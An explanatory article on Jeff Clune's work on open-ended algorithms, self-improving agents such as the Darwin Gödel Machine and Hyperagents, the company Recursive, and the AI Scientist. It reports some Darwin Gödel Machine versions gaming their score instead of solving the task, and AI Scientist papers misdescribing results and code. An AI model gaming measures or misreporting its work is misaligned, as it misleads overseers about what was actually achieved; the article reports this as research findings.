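# Jeff Clune on open-ended AI, self-improving systems and AI risk

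## Who is Jeff Clune, and what are open-ended and AI-generating algorithms?

Jeff Clune is a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia. His first two degrees were in philosophy, and he earned his doctorate in computer science at Michigan State University in 2010. He works on open-ended algorithms, which are programs that keep producing new problems and new solutions without a fixed final goal. He also works on what he calls AI-generating algorithms, or AI-GAs, which would produce general AI by learning its parts rather than having people design them. By general AI he means, roughly, AI at least as smart as humans.

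Clune has worked in both universities and companies, according to his curriculum vitae. While a professor at the University of Wyoming, he helped lead a start-up, Geometric Intelligence, which Uber bought and turned into Uber AI Labs. He was a founding member and senior research manager there from 2017 to 2019. He led a research team at OpenAI from 2020 to 2022, joined UBC in 2021 and became a full professor there in 2024. In January 2026 he co-founded Recursive, a company that builds self-improving AI. Richard Socher, formerly chief scientist at Salesforce, leads the company, according to The Next Web (2026).

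Clune also holds a Canada CIFAR (Canadian Institute for Advanced Research) AI Chair at the Vector Institute in Toronto. The chairs are the centrepiece of a national strategy, begun in 2017, to recruit AI researchers and keep them in the country. Each chair gives a professor flexible long-term funding and support for training graduate students and postdoctoral fellows. Holders work at a Canadian university and belong to one of three national AI institutes, including Vector. There are now 143 chairs, and *Government of Canada and CIFAR announce $24M investment in top AI Talent* (Davidson, 2026) lists Clune's among those renewed on 21 May 2026. He dates the post from 2022, though his CIFAR profile page, *Jeff Clune*, gives 2021.

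From 2023 to 2025, Clune was a Senior Research Advisor at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. When he announced the move in February 2023, he wrote that he would work there on AI-generating algorithms and open-ended learning. The papers he co-authored with DeepMind's teams are about the SIMA agents, which act in virtual worlds, and Genie, a model that generates such worlds. Clune's interest in generated worlds comes from his view of how difficult things get invented.

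### Stepping stones and archives

Aiming straight at a goal tends to fail when the goal is ambitious enough. Kenneth Stanley, who later worked with Clune at Uber AI Labs, came to this idea through Picbreeder, a website for breeding pictures. The site showed visitors 15 similar images, and when they clicked on the one that looked most interesting, it showed them a new set of variations on it. According to Quanta Magazine (2019), a picture on the site became a race car and changed Stanley's life. A visitor who had set out to make a car by clicking only on the most car-like shapes would have had almost nothing to guide their choices.

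Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, distinguishes two ways in which a goal can mislead a search. First, the reward may be sparse. In an example he borrows from Stanley and Joel Lehman, anyone who tried to breed intelligence from bacteria by selecting for IQ scores would get no signal, because the bacteria would all score the same. Second, the reward may be deceptive, so that each small improvement leads further into a dead end. Engineers paid to heat food ever faster would not have invented the microwave oven, which came out of work on radar. Radar was a stepping stone, something that led to the eventual goal despite having no evident value for it beforehand.

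Nobody can tell in advance which solutions will be stepping stones, so a search should keep many of them. Lehman and Stanley's novelty search stores past behaviours in an archive and favours new ones that differ most from them, ignoring the objective. On some problems with dead ends, it succeeds where a search for the objective fails. But it doesn't select for quality, and Clune doubts that novelty alone could reproduce anything like biological evolution.

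He and his colleagues therefore developed "quality diversity" algorithms, which keep the best solution of each type. A search for walking robots might keep an archive of the fastest walker for each combination of height and weight. If a variant of the tall, thin champion is short and fat, and faster than the current short, fat champion, it replaces that champion. Clune calls this goal switching, and it allows the search to use a discovery made in pursuit of one goal for another. In work published in *Nature*, his group used such an archive to let a damaged robot recover within one or two minutes.

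### What counts as open-ended

In all of these searches the environment stays fixed, which limits what they can find. Researchers had long used "open-ended" informally for a process without that limit. In 2024, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a formal definition in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, which cites Clune but was not written by him. They call a system open-ended if the sequence of things it produces is both novel and learnable to an observer.

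Suppose the observer has seen everything the system produced up to time *t* and tries to predict what it will produce at a later time *T*. Write ℓ(*t*, *T*) for the size of the error. The system is novel if, whatever the observer has seen so far, something harder to predict always lies further ahead:

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

It is learnable if seeing more of the history always makes a given later item easier to predict:

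$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t<t'<T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over any randomness in what the system produces.

Two imaginary televisions show why the definition requires both novelty and learnability. The first displays only static. An observer soon learns the statistics of the static, and after that nothing on the screen is new, even though no single frame is predictable. The second switches at intervals to an arbitrary new kind of noise. Each new channel is novel, but the earlier ones don't help the observer predict it, so the sequence isn't learnable.

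Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. A machine that kept designing better aircraft would be open-ended to a student of aerospace engineering, but not to a mouse, which could learn nothing from the designs, or to a sufficiently advanced alien, which would find nothing new in them. The answer also depends on how long the observer watches. Hughes and colleagues count AdA, a DeepMind agent trained on a vast range of tasks in a simulated 3D world, as open-ended for only about a month of training, after which the novelty levels off. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, also meets the definition because it kept finding strategies that were new to experts and that they could learn from, though only in Go.

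The definition does not settle which novelties are "interesting" or worth having, which is an old problem. That judgement is now part of the error measure, because the observer chooses which features to predict. Hughes and colleagues accept this and treat humans as the observers who matter most.

### AI-generating algorithms

Clune's 2019 paper, written while he was at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, applies open-endedness to building general AI and argues against the approach most of his field was taking. He calls that approach the manual path. Researchers first discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time, and then somebody assembles them. His "very partial" list of candidate blocks has dozens of entries, from convolution (a way of processing images) to theory of mind. He thinks assembling them would be extraordinarily difficult. A block that works well with some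 others may fail with the rest, and a machine made of dozens of opaque parts is very hard to debug. The job might also take a dedicated team years, on the scale of the Apollo programme, in a profession that rewards small teams for publishing several papers a year.

An AI-GA would learn the blocks instead. Clune rests the proposal on three "pillars":

- **Learning architectures.** An algorithm searches for the layout of the neural network, which people otherwise design by hand. By 2019 searches of this kind had already set records on standard image-recognition tests.
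- **Learning the learning algorithms.** An outer training process produces a network that is good at learning. One method finds starting weights from which a little ordinary training suffices for any task of a given family. Another trains a network whose internal activity does the learning. Clune's group used an approach of this sort to train a network to learn 600 tasks in a row without the usual problem of each new task overwriting the last.
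- **Generating environments.** An algorithm invents the worlds and tasks that the learner trains on, and puts them in a useful order.

Clune considered generating environments the least studied of these and probably the hardest. Self-play, in which an agent plays against copies of itself, had produced superb Go players, but no amount of it in Go will yield an agent that can drive or write poetry, because self-play doesn't change the game. He preferred an algorithm that keeps inventing new environments along with their solutions, expecting that general AI would eventually emerge as the solution to one of them.

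He argued that this might be the faster route, partly on historical grounds. In computer vision, researchers first programmed the whole system by hand, then designed only the features by hand and let the machine learn how to use them. From about 2012 they let it learn everything, and the learned systems performed better. Clune expected the same to happen to the design of machine learning systems. He also argued that AI-GAs could use any amount of computing power as it became cheaper, that small teams could start at once, and that researchers would need to find fewer building blocks. Finally, the method has a precedent in Darwinian evolution, a simple algorithm that produced the human mind.

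It took a planet and billions of years to do so, which is the main argument for the manual path. The manual path uses scarce computing power more efficiently, and Clune conceded that it might produce general AI before there was enough computing power to run an AI-GA. He also accepted that it might need only a few building blocks, though he said that a handful of simple principles from which everything else is learned would look more like an AI-GA. He thought the AI-GA path was more likely to produce general AI first, but with "high uncertainty".

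A harder objection is that the environment generator needs some way to tell which of the endless possible environments are worth making. Clune suggested rewarding an environment when agents from earlier environments learn it faster than beginners do and still have something left to learn in it, but he said he had no settled answer. If choosing good problems takes general intelligence, the proposal has moved the difficulty to the generator without reducing it.

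Events since 2019 fit neither path neatly. The most capable systems of 2026 are foundation models, large networks that owe much of their ability to human-made data, whereas the purest form of an AI-GA would start from almost nothing. Clune had allowed for a mixture, suggesting that an environment generator might draw on the internet, and he has continued the programme under its old name. His invited talk at a machine-learning conference workshop in April 2026 was titled *Open-Ended, Quality Diversity, and AI-Generating Algorithms in the Era of Foundation Models*.

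### POET: inventing problems and solving them

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019), with Clune and Stanley as joint senior authors, describes the first working attempt by Clune's group to generate environments. In a simple two-dimensional world, a two-legged walker has to cross an obstacle course. A small neural network reads 24 numbers about the walker's body and the ground ahead and controls four motors at the hips and knees. The walker gains points for moving forward and loses 100 for falling. It solves a course by reaching the far end with at least 230 points.

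A short list of numbers describes each course: the height of the stumps, the width of the gaps, the height and number of the steps, the roughness of the ground. POET starts with one flat course and one untrained walker, and then repeats a cycle:

1. **Mutation.** Once a walker scores 200 on its course, that course may have offspring. POET copies its numbers and changes some of them a little, raising a stump by 0.2 units, say, or widening a gap by 0.4.
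2. **Filtering.** POET tests each new course and keeps it only if the score falls between 50 and 300. Below 50 the course is too hard for the current walkers to learn from, and above 300 it is too easy to teach them anything. Among those that pass, the courses least like earlier ones have priority. The population holds 20 active courses, and the oldest drop out to make room.
3. **Training.** Every walker practises on its own course. The training method makes 512 slightly altered copies of the walker's network, scores them all, and shifts the network towards the alterations that did well.
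4. **Transfer.** At intervals POET tries the walkers on each other's courses. If a visitor beats the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

In one case, transfer made a harder course a stepping stone to better walking on an easier one. On flat ground, a walker had learned to shuffle along in a crouch, which was good enough there. Its course produced a child course with low stumps, where a copy of the walker kept tripping and eventually learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, the upright walker moved back to the flat course and replaced the crouching one. After further training there, it scored 349, compared with 309 for the original croucher after the same amount of training.

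Wang and colleagues then took hard courses that POET had invented and solved, and trained new walkers directly on them with the same training method. Five attempts on each course, each lasting up to 16,000 training steps, all fell far short of the 230 mark. The best scores were 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on very rough ground and 13.6 on high stumps. The reward was deceptive, in that the walkers learned to stop at the first serious obstacle because standing still lost fewer points than falling.

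In another comparison, the researchers trained the walker on a sequence of courses that grew gradually harder, from flat ground to the target course. This often worked at the lowest of three difficulty levels but fell clearly short at the two higher ones. Without transfer, POET solved no courses at the highest level.

These results support the claim about stepping stones, but every course in the comparison was one that POET had already solved, so POET could not lose. It might never have solved a hard course chosen in advance, and Wang and colleagues say that it is not guaranteed to solve a given target. The step-by-step control also received only as much training as POET had spent on the target's own line of ancestors. That budget excluded the training spent on the population's other branches, which supplied the chance of a lucky transfer. The comparison with transfer switched off does not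 depend on choosing targets in this way, so it is probably the best evidence in the paper.

### From obstacle courses to generated worlds

POET could vary only the stumps, gaps, steps and roughness of its courses. It could not add doors, water or mathematics, and Clune named this as a drawback. In a follow-up paper, *Enhanced POET* (2020), members of the team wrote that the original still struggled to balance creativity with optimisation. In the long run, Clune wanted a way of describing environments that could express any possible learning environment, a property he called "Darwin Complete". He also recognised that a space containing every possible world may be too large to search.

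Genie narrows the space by learning from video what worlds look like. In *Genie*, Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 11 billion parameters on 30,000 hours of internet video of two-dimensional platform games. From a single picture, even a child's sketch or a photograph, the model generates a playable scene frame by frame. Bruce and colleagues credit Clune with technical and strategic advice rather than the core work.

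Such videos do not record which buttons the player pressed, so Genie infers the actions. During training, one part of the model takes the frames so far and the next frame, and summarises what changed as one of eight codes. Another part must reconstruct the next frame from only the earlier frames and the code. Because there are only eight codes, they come to stand for the changes that matter most, such as moving or jumping. After training, the user picks a number from 0 to 7, which replaces the inferred code. The user has to learn what each number does, as with the buttons of an unfamiliar controller, but its effect stays the same from one world to another.

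Genie could help open-ended learning because it makes a new world from any picture, and a shortage of rich and varied worlds is one of the main limits on training agents by trial and error. Bruce and colleagues cite Clune's 2019 paper on this point. Their evidence was preliminary. In their one test with agents, they used Genie's inferred actions to label videos of expert play in CoinRun, a game that Genie had almost certainly not been trained on, and trained an agent to imitate the experts. With as few as 200 examples linking the inferred actions to real buttons, the agent did as well as one that had the true actions from the start. This shows that the inferred actions carry over to a new game, but not that an agent can improve inside generated worlds. Genie also had no equivalent of POET's filter to choose which world to make next. Its worlds were short-lived, since Genie's memory covered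 only 16 frames, and it produced about one frame a second.

Clune co-authored Genie 2, according to Vector Institute's *Jeff Clune*. He says on his curriculum vitae that Genie 3 built on the original work and that the driverless-car company Waymo uses it as a training simulator.

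## How do his self-improving systems work, and how well?

POET could measure whether a course was too hard, too easy or too similar to an earlier one, but it had no way to measure whether a course was worth learning. Clune had left that problem open in 2019. Formulas for novelty don't solve it, because a search can satisfy them with endless trivial variations, such as pushing a box to each of a thousand slightly different spots.

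Foundation models offered another way. They can stand in for a human judge because they have learned from a great deal of text in which people show what they find interesting or dull. Clune used a language model this way in OMNI (Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness), which he developed with Jenny Zhang, Lehman and Stanley. The model receives a list of tasks that an agent can already do and picks out new ones that would be interestingly different. In a successor, OMNI-EPIC, the model also writes each new environment as code, which allows far more variety than POET's short list of numbers. But because the model learned what is interesting from people, it may reject a stepping stone that no person would have found interesting.

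Clune's group then used foundation models and archives to design agents. An agent here is a foundation model plus the code and tools that let it act, and people usually write that code by hand. In Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS), by Shengran Hu, Cong Lu and Clune, a model writes it. The model draws on an archive of earlier agents, writes a new one as a program, tests it on a benchmark and adds it to the archive. However, as Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, the designing agent never changes, so even if it designs a better programmer than itself, that programmer isn't used to create the next design.

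### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine lets each agent redesign itself. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed more than 20 years ago. That machine would rewrite its own code only after finding a mathematical proof that the change would help. Nobody can produce such proofs for realistic AI systems. Even a tool for running tests may help a coding agent in one set-up but confuse it in another. Zhang and colleagues therefore designed their system to make a change and test the result, without requiring a proof.

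They chose coding because changing an agent's code is itself a coding task. If an agent gets better at fixing other people's software, they reasoned, it should also get better at modifying itself. Their first agent was deliberately simple. It ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had a command line and a file editor that could only overwrite whole files. From there the system repeated a cycle 80 times:

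1. **Choose a parent.** The system picks an agent from the archive at random, with odds that favour high scores and few existing offspring.
2. **Find a weakness.** A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a request to a software engineer.
3. **Rewrite the code.** The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
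4. **Test the child.** The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks and, if it can still edit code, another 50 or so. On the costlier benchmark, the top performers attempt a further 140.
5. **Keep it if it works.** The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

In the first step, the chance of choosing agent *i* is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

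where α*ᵢ* is the share of tasks it solves and *nᵢ* is the number of its working children. An agent that solves half its tasks and has nine children gets a weight of 0.05. A childless agent that solves only a fifth gets almost the same weight, 0.047. Weak agents therefore keep a real chance of becoming stepping stones.

The researchers tested the agents on SWE-bench, which consists of real problems in open-source Python projects, and Polyglot, which consists of programming exercises in six languages. The starting agent solved 20.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, and the best of its descendants solved 50.0%. The best openly available agent that people had built on the same Claude model scored 51.0% on the same tasks. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the system's score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

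A human engineer might have made many of the changes. One agent gained the ability to view selected lines of a file, and another to replace a single passage instead of the whole file. Later versions checked that they had changed the program and not just its tests, and tried again if they hadn't. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their own parents.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with parts removed. For Polyglot, they made these comparisons on a subset of about 50 tasks, where the full system did better than it did on the whole benchmark.

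| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive made the biggest difference. Without it, one bad change could spoil everything that followed, and the system made almost no progress. Self-modification mattered less. When the starting agent made all the changes, as in ADAS, the system still achieved about 60% of the full gain on each benchmark.

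The compared systems also differed in cost. A full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000, while the versions without self-modification or without the archive cost about $10,000 each. The researchers report repeat runs of the full system only on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The Polyglot result is therefore unlikely to be a fluke, but the SWE-bench differences are less certain.

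The improvements sometimes carried over to other models. On SWE-bench, the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19.0% with the starting agent's code and 59.5% with the evolved code. On Polyglot, where OpenAI's o3-mini had powered the agents during testing, the evolved code raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score only from 35.6% to 36.8%. Many of the changes the system found there may have made up for weaknesses specific to o3-mini.

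The system improved only the code around the models and never changed their weights, the numbers set during training. Zhang and colleagues say that an agent could in principle rewrite its own training program and produce a new model, but they left that to future work because of the expense. The scores are also well out of date. By June 2026, models had come close to 100% on SWE-bench, according to Anthropic's article *When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark, 2026). In a side experiment with a different target, some versions raised their scores by gaming the measure instead of solving the problem.

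### Hyperagents

Researchers designed a central step of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which diagnosed a weakness and wrote the request for an improvement, and the agents could not change it. The design also depended on using a test where better performance meant greater skill at self-modification. An agent that improved at writing poetry, for example, would not become better at editing its own code as a result.

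In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to remove both limits. Clune is a co-author whose role was to give feedback on the method and the manuscript. A hyperagent is a single program with one part that performs the task and another that modifies the program. The second part can also modify itself, so the system can change how it looks for improvements. The system still uses the archive and the researchers' rules for choosing parents and scoring children.

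On Polyglot, the new system improved about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine had, though it wasn't designed specifically for coding. The researchers then tried two quite different tasks. In the first, agents predicted whether conferences had accepted or rejected AI papers, and the best agents reached a median accuracy of 71% across five runs. In the second, the agent wrote the reward that a simulated four-legged robot would learn from. After practising on rewards for walking, it had to write one that would get the robot's body as high as possible. Its rewards almost always led the robot to jump, while agents from a Darwin Gödel Machine that the researchers had adapted by hand often wrote rewards that only made the robot stand tall.

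The hyperagents clearly beat the unadapted Darwin Gödel Machine on both tasks, but their lead over the hand-adapted version was not statistically significant. The first agent scored zero at predicting decisions only because it gave its answers in the wrong format, which exaggerates the hyperagents' gain on that task.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether hyperagents had learned anything general about making improvements. They took hyperagents from the paper-review and robot runs and had them build graders for olympiad mathematics. To isolate what the hyperagents had already learned, the researchers froze the part that makes modifications. Within 50 attempts, these hyperagents produced graders with a median accuracy of 63%, while an untrained hyperagent's graders stayed at zero. Transferring only the modifying part worked almost as well, at 62%. In their earlier runs, the hyperagents had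 written a tool for tracking scores and a memory for recording what had worked and why, and both were useful in the new task.

### Recursive and its first results

Several of the people behind this work now pursue it commercially at Recursive. Besides Socher, Clune's co-founders there include Tim Rocktäschel, a professor at University College London and a co-author of the DeepMind definition of open-endedness, and, according to The Next Web, Yuandong Tian, a former research director at Meta. Brandom (2026), in *What happens when AI starts building itself?*, also names Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook, among those who joined Socher at the company. Four Recursive employees wrote the Darwin Gödel Machine paper with Clune, according to *Recursive Superintelligence*, a page by GV, one of the company's lead investors.

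Recursive launched publicly in May 2026 with more than $650 million in funding, at a valuation of $4.65 billion. GV (Google's venture capital arm) and Greycroft led the investment, and the chip makers Nvidia and AMD took part. At the time, Recursive had no released product and, according to Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise* (2026), fewer than 30 staff. In July it signed a multi-year, $410 million agreement to run its research system on Amazon's cloud, according to Amazon's *Recursive Signs $410 Million Multi-Year Collaboration with AWS to Scale Self-Improving AI* (2026).

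Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, published on 11 June 2026, gives the company's first results. The company's system proposes an idea, writes the code, runs an experiment and uses the result to choose the next idea. It follows many lines of research at once and combines the promising ones. Before counting a result as progress, it checks for tricks that raise the score without real improvement.

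Recursive tested the system on three benchmarks. The NanoChat task is to train the best small language model in five minutes on one graphics processor (GPU). The score is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of new text, so lower is better. The NanoGPT speedrun is a race to train a small language model to a set standard. The SOL-ExecBench task is to speed up 235 kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on a GPU. A score of 1.0 represents the hardware's estimated limit.

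| Benchmark | Previous best | Recursive |
|---|---|---|
| NanoChat, bits per byte | 0.9372 | 0.9109 |
| NanoGPT speedrun, training time | 79.7 seconds | 77.5 seconds |
| SOL-ExecBench, mean score | 0.699 | 0.754 |

The NanoChat result is impressive because several dozen people, with hundreds of agents, had worked together on the previous best solution. Recursive's version trained to the same quality about 1.3 times faster. The system also started from a much weaker plain model and improved its score from 1.059 to 0.9344. Recursive acknowledges that the system's underlying models may already have known many of the published techniques, so the system did not necessarily discover them independently.

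The system improved the speedrun record by less than 3%, though people had already been lowering that record for two years. On SOL-ExecBench, it closed 18% of the remaining gap to the estimated limit.

### Does the improvement compound?

Improvement compounds when each gain makes the next one easier to find. One way to test for this is to give an improved system and an unimproved one the same new problem and see which makes faster progress. This is a better test than looking for a rising score, which ordinary trial and error on a fixed target also produces.

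The Darwin Gödel Machine offers some indirect evidence that evolved agents are better at producing new agents that work. On SWE-bench, 51.3% of new agents could still edit code when agents modified themselves, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made all the changes. But a benchmark score is an imperfect guide to that ability, and later researchers have looked for a better one. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists among the successors, guides its search with a measure based on whole family lines of agents.

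Hyperagents provides the most direct test of whether improvements compound. After the 50-attempt experiment, the researchers let the experienced hyperagents and a fresh one modify themselves for 200 attempts at grading mathematics. The experienced ones reached 64% and the fresh one 61%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues note that gains get harder to make as scores rise, which may have hidden an advantage. Still, compounding should have kept the experienced hyperagents ahead, and the fresh one largely caught up, so their experience looks more like a useful head start. The researchers say their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

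Recursive's results don't show whether its research system became better at research, because they measure only what it produced. Faster kernels and better training methods could eventually help build a stronger model for the system to run on, and the system would then have improved itself. Socher (2026) drew a similar distinction in a talk, separating genuinely self-improving systems from short optimisation runs on tasks like NanoChat. When he announced the Amazon deal, he predicted that the company's advantage "will compound".

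The speedrun could become a better test over time. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, values such contests because they resemble real AI research and provide a record of human progress for comparison. Prime Intellect, an AI company, tried general-purpose models on a related contest that counts training steps instead of seconds. Its *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* describes 153 runs, in which the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, cut the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,726. The human record was 2,600. Prime Intellect found that none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method and that the choice of model made a large difference. Some of a research system's success may therefore come from the model it uses rather than from its search method.

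One objection to Recursive's whole approach is that every major AI lab already uses its own models to build the next ones. Favaro and Clark report that Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, with little detailed instruction, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. In Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Anthropic's agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and outperformed human researchers on an open problem about training strong models with help from weaker ones. The large labs can also change the model itself, which the Darwin Gödel Machine could not do.

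Recursive said in its launch statement, quoted in The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, that open-ended algorithms will get there fastest. The table above doesn't test this claim, because it compares Recursive's system with earlier records, not with the same system without open-ended search. The best support is still that the Darwin Gödel Machine failed to progress without its archive, and that experiment used models that are now far behind the best.

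Clune told *Der Spiegel* that the chance of self-improving AI is about 10% within two years and 50% within five (Schlak, 2026, *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?*). He compares the field to image generation before 2016, and says that solutions to all the obstacles exist but need refining. Zitong Yang, who wrote his Stanford doctoral dissertation on self-improving AI, is less sure. He told Schlak that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve, and that AI is not yet good enough at judging its own results. If a system can't distinguish good changes from bad ones, its self-improvement may stop after the first round. Recursive's tests largely avoided this problem because the company chose benchmarks with clear scores that are hard to cheat.

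## What has the AI Scientist shown about automating research?

The AI Scientist is an attempt to automate machine-learning research from the first idea to the finished paper. This includes choosing a question, deciding what would answer it and noticing when a result is wrong, usually without a benchmark score to aim at. Sakana AI, a start-up in Tokyo, built it with Clune's group at UBC and researchers at Oxford.

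Clune's role was mainly supervisory. The project's *Nature* paper, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), credits him with guidance, technical advice and writing. He also oversaw the application for ethics approval and helped judge the system's papers. Chris Lu had the original idea and built the first working version. Cong Lu and Shengran Hu, who had developed ADAS with Clune, also worked on the project. Sakana AI does not pay Clune.

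### From an idea to a reviewed paper

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Scientist*, describe the first version, released that August. It needs a template, which is a small working program that people have written, such as one that trains a language model on Shakespeare. From there it goes through five steps:

1. **Idea.** A language model looks at an archive of earlier ideas and proposes a new one. It adds a plan of experiments and rates the idea for interest, novelty and feasibility.
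2. **Novelty check.** The model searches Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers, and drops the idea if it is too close to existing work.
3. **Experiments.** A coding assistant called Aider edits the template and runs up to five experiments in order. If the code crashes, Aider sees the error message and gets up to four more attempts. It takes notes after each experiment and revises the plan.
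4. **Write-up.** Aider fills in a blank conference paper section by section, using the notes and graphs. The system then searches for related work to cite.
5. **Review.** OpenAI's GPT-4o reads the text and scores it under the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It writes five reviews and combines them into one verdict.

Each paper cost about $10 to $15 to produce. The team tried the system on three topics, with about 50 ideas for each. On one topic, 38 of 51 ideas became complete papers when the system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 16 did when it used GPT-4o. The automated reviewer gave the Claude papers an average score of 3.8, on a scale where accepted NeurIPS papers average about 6.

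Lu and colleagues examined one of these papers closely. Its main numbers matched the experiment logs, and the method improved some results. But the paper described a rise in error from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement", and it named the wrong graphics processors because the system had guessed. The team also suspected that the method worked for a different reason than the paper gave. They compared the system to a beginning researcher who can carry out an idea but can't fully explain why it succeeds. They advised readers to treat its papers as hints to follow up rather than take them at face value.

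In principle, the system adds finished papers and their reviews to its archive so later ideas can build on earlier findings. That would make it the kind of open-ended search Clune advocates. In these tests, however, the team saved time by generating ideas without waiting for the reviews. Average scores did not fall, which suggests the feedback had added little. The system also tended to propose very similar ideas across runs.

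### A tree of experiments

Version 2 does not use the template. According to *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025), the system starts from a broad topic, writes its own code and downloads public datasets. It also searches the literature while still forming an idea.

The other main change is how it experiments. Version 1 worked in a single sequence, with each change building on the last, which Yamada and colleagues found short-sighted. Version 2 builds a tree in which each branch is a different variation on an experiment. It works in four stages: it gets a basic version running, tunes the settings, carries out the main experiments, and removes parts of the method to see which ones matter.

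At each step the system picks several experiments from the tree and extends them in parallel. Sometimes it picks one that crashed and tries to repair it. Otherwise it picks the one a language model judges most promising and tries to improve it. A model that can read images checks the graphs. At the end of a stage, the system repeats the best experiment several times to measure how much the results vary, then starts the next stage from that experiment. Producing a paper takes from several hours to about 15 hours.

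Yamada and colleagues cite Clune's work on open-endedness as one inspiration for the tree, though the resemblance is only partial. The tree keeps alternatives open within a stage, but it favours those that look best and carries only one experiment into the next stage, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine kept weaker agents too.

### The workshop test

The team sent three papers written by version 2 to the I Can't Believe It's Not Better workshop at ICLR 2025, another leading machine-learning conference. The workshop collects negative and unexpected results. Its organisers and the conference's leaders agreed to the test, and UBC's ethics board approved it. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones, and they could decline to review such papers.

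The system produced about 40 ideas for the workshop, and the team chose three. They ran the full system several times on each idea and submitted the best paper from each set. Nobody edited the code, results or text. Yamada and colleagues liken this to a professor deciding which students' work is ready to send out. They wanted to know whether the system could produce even one paper that would pass, and left how often it could do so for later. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a review of the field, recommends judging such systems partly by how much hidden human work is behind a result. The selection matters by that standard because the three submissions were better than the system's typical output.

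Sakana AI's *AI Scientist ICLR2025 Workshop Experiment* lists the reviewers' scores out of 10 for three papers. The first received 6, 7 and 6, the second 3, 7 and 4, and the third 3, 3 and 3. The first paper's average of 6.33 was above the workshop's acceptance threshold and put it in roughly the top 45% of submissions.

The team then withdrew the paper, as arranged beforehand, because researchers had not yet agreed whether to publish AI-written papers. The organisers therefore never made a final decision. They said they would very probably have accepted the paper, though Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) notes that they could in theory have rejected it.

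The successful paper was about helping neural networks handle new combinations of familiar parts. The system proposed penalising a network for changing its internal representation too much from one step to the next. In tests on artificial arithmetic problems, the penalty did not help and sometimes made performance worse. The reviewers liked the clear account of a failure, but wanted a better justification for expecting the method to work.

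The team's own check found more serious faults. The training and test data overlapped by about 57%, so the experiment was a poor test of how the network handles new data. The paper was also unclear about which part of the network was penalised, and one of its graphs contradicted its text. Neither of the two published reviews mentions the overlap, which the team found by examining the code. One of the reviewers recommended acceptance while reporting that they had quite likely not understood central parts of the paper.

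The second paper, on detecting crop pests, described training on several datasets together, but the code had trained a separate model on each. The system had also written code that combined the datasets properly, but that code crashed, so the system used a version that ran.

A workshop is easier to get into than the main conference because it takes short, preliminary work. This one accepted 70% of submissions, while the main conference accepted 32%. At that rate, the workshop would have accepted about two of three average papers, so one out of three is not a strong result. In Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*, Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, said that a mediocre graduate student could do as well. The team concluded that none of the three papers was good enough for the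 main conference, and Clune called them "okay but not great".

The workshop's theme may also have helped, because the workshop welcomed failed ideas and a bug can make a good idea look like a failure. Sakana AI replies that science suffers when researchers publish only their successes, and says it chose the workshop for its broad scope.

Clune put the cost of a paper at about $140. That figure probably covers only one long run, which takes roughly 15 hours, and leaves out the runs whose papers the team discarded.

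### Do stronger models write better papers?

The *Nature* paper, published in March 2026, brings the two versions together and adds a test of how the quality of the AI Scientist's papers depends on the underlying model. Human reviewers could not have graded so many papers, so the team used an improved automated reviewer and checked it against real ICLR decisions. To compare it with human reviewers, they used an experiment in which NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its 2021 submissions to two separate committees.

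The main measure is balanced accuracy, which averages how often the reviewer accepts papers the conference accepted and how often it rejects papers the conference rejected. Random guessing scores about 50%.

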